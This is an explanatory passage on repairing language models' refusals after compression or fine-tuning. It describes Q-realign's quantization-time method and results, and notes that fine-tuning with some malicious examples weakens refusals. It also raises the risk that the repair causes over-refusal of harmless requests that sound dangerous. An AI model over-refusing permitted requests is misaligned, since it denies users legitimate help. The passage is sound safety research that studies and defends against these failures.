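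Distillation can repair a compressed build by training it to imitate its reference model, as *Right On Q* did for long reasoning. The same training could restore refusals, but only if the prompts include harmful requests, and the build would also learn to copy any harmful replies the reference model gives.

An approach that needs less compute is to choose the rounding that changes the model's output least, as *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* does. But this method also minimizes an average, so it could damage refusals and still come very close to its target. If one in 1,000 calibration passages contains a harmful request, doubling the divergence on those passages raises the average divergence by only about 0.1%. Adding harmful requests to the calibration text and giving them more weight should help.

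### Realignment during quantization

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair damage from an earlier step. Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even if the data is harmless. Q-realign tries to restore them while the software is choosing the quantization settings:

1. For each layer of the original chat model, it trains a simple classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations.
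2. It runs both kinds of request through the fine-tuned model while adjusting the quantizer's scaling and clipping settings.
3. For harmless requests, it keeps each layer's output close to that of the fine-tuned model.
4. For harmful requests, it pushes the activations towards the side that the classifier recognizes as harmful.

The last step uses the penalty $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the classifier's score and a positive score means harmful. The penalty for a harmful request is 2.13 at a score of −2 and 0.13 at a score of +2. The adjustment therefore concentrates on harmful requests that the fine-tuned model no longer represents as harmful.

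In the main comparison across models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were malicious. The harmful score is measured on openly harmful requests, and lower is safer. Accuracy is measured on MMLU.

| Model | Harmful score, fine-tuned | Harmful score, Q-realign | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 44.2 | 8.7 | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8% | 66.5% |
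| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3% | 72.8% |

Q-realign had a lower harmful score than the competing defences on all three models. It repaired a 7-billion-parameter model in about 40 minutes on one consumer GPU. But the repair was incomplete. When 20% of the fine-tuning examples were malicious, the repaired LLaMA2-7B still had a harmful score of 11.0, compared with 3.1 for a copy fine-tuned on clean data with no defence.

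These results don't show that Q-realign can fix a build that lost its refusals through compression. Tan and colleagues repaired damage from fine-tuning in models of up to 9 billion parameters, using 8-bit weights and activations. Rounding weights to 8 bits has done little harm to refusal, but a 4-bit build has larger rounding errors, and adjusting only the scaling and clipping might not correct them.

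The main results also don't report over-refusal. Pushing harmful requests away from harmless ones could also move harmless requests that only sound dangerous, and the model might then refuse them. MMLU accuracy wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because MMLU questions rarely resemble harmful requests.

Reviewing a build repaired this way requires two reference models. On the company's own task, the build should match the fine-tuned model as closely as possible. Its refusals should be compared with those of the original chat model, because the repair is meant to move them away from the fine-tuned model's behaviour.
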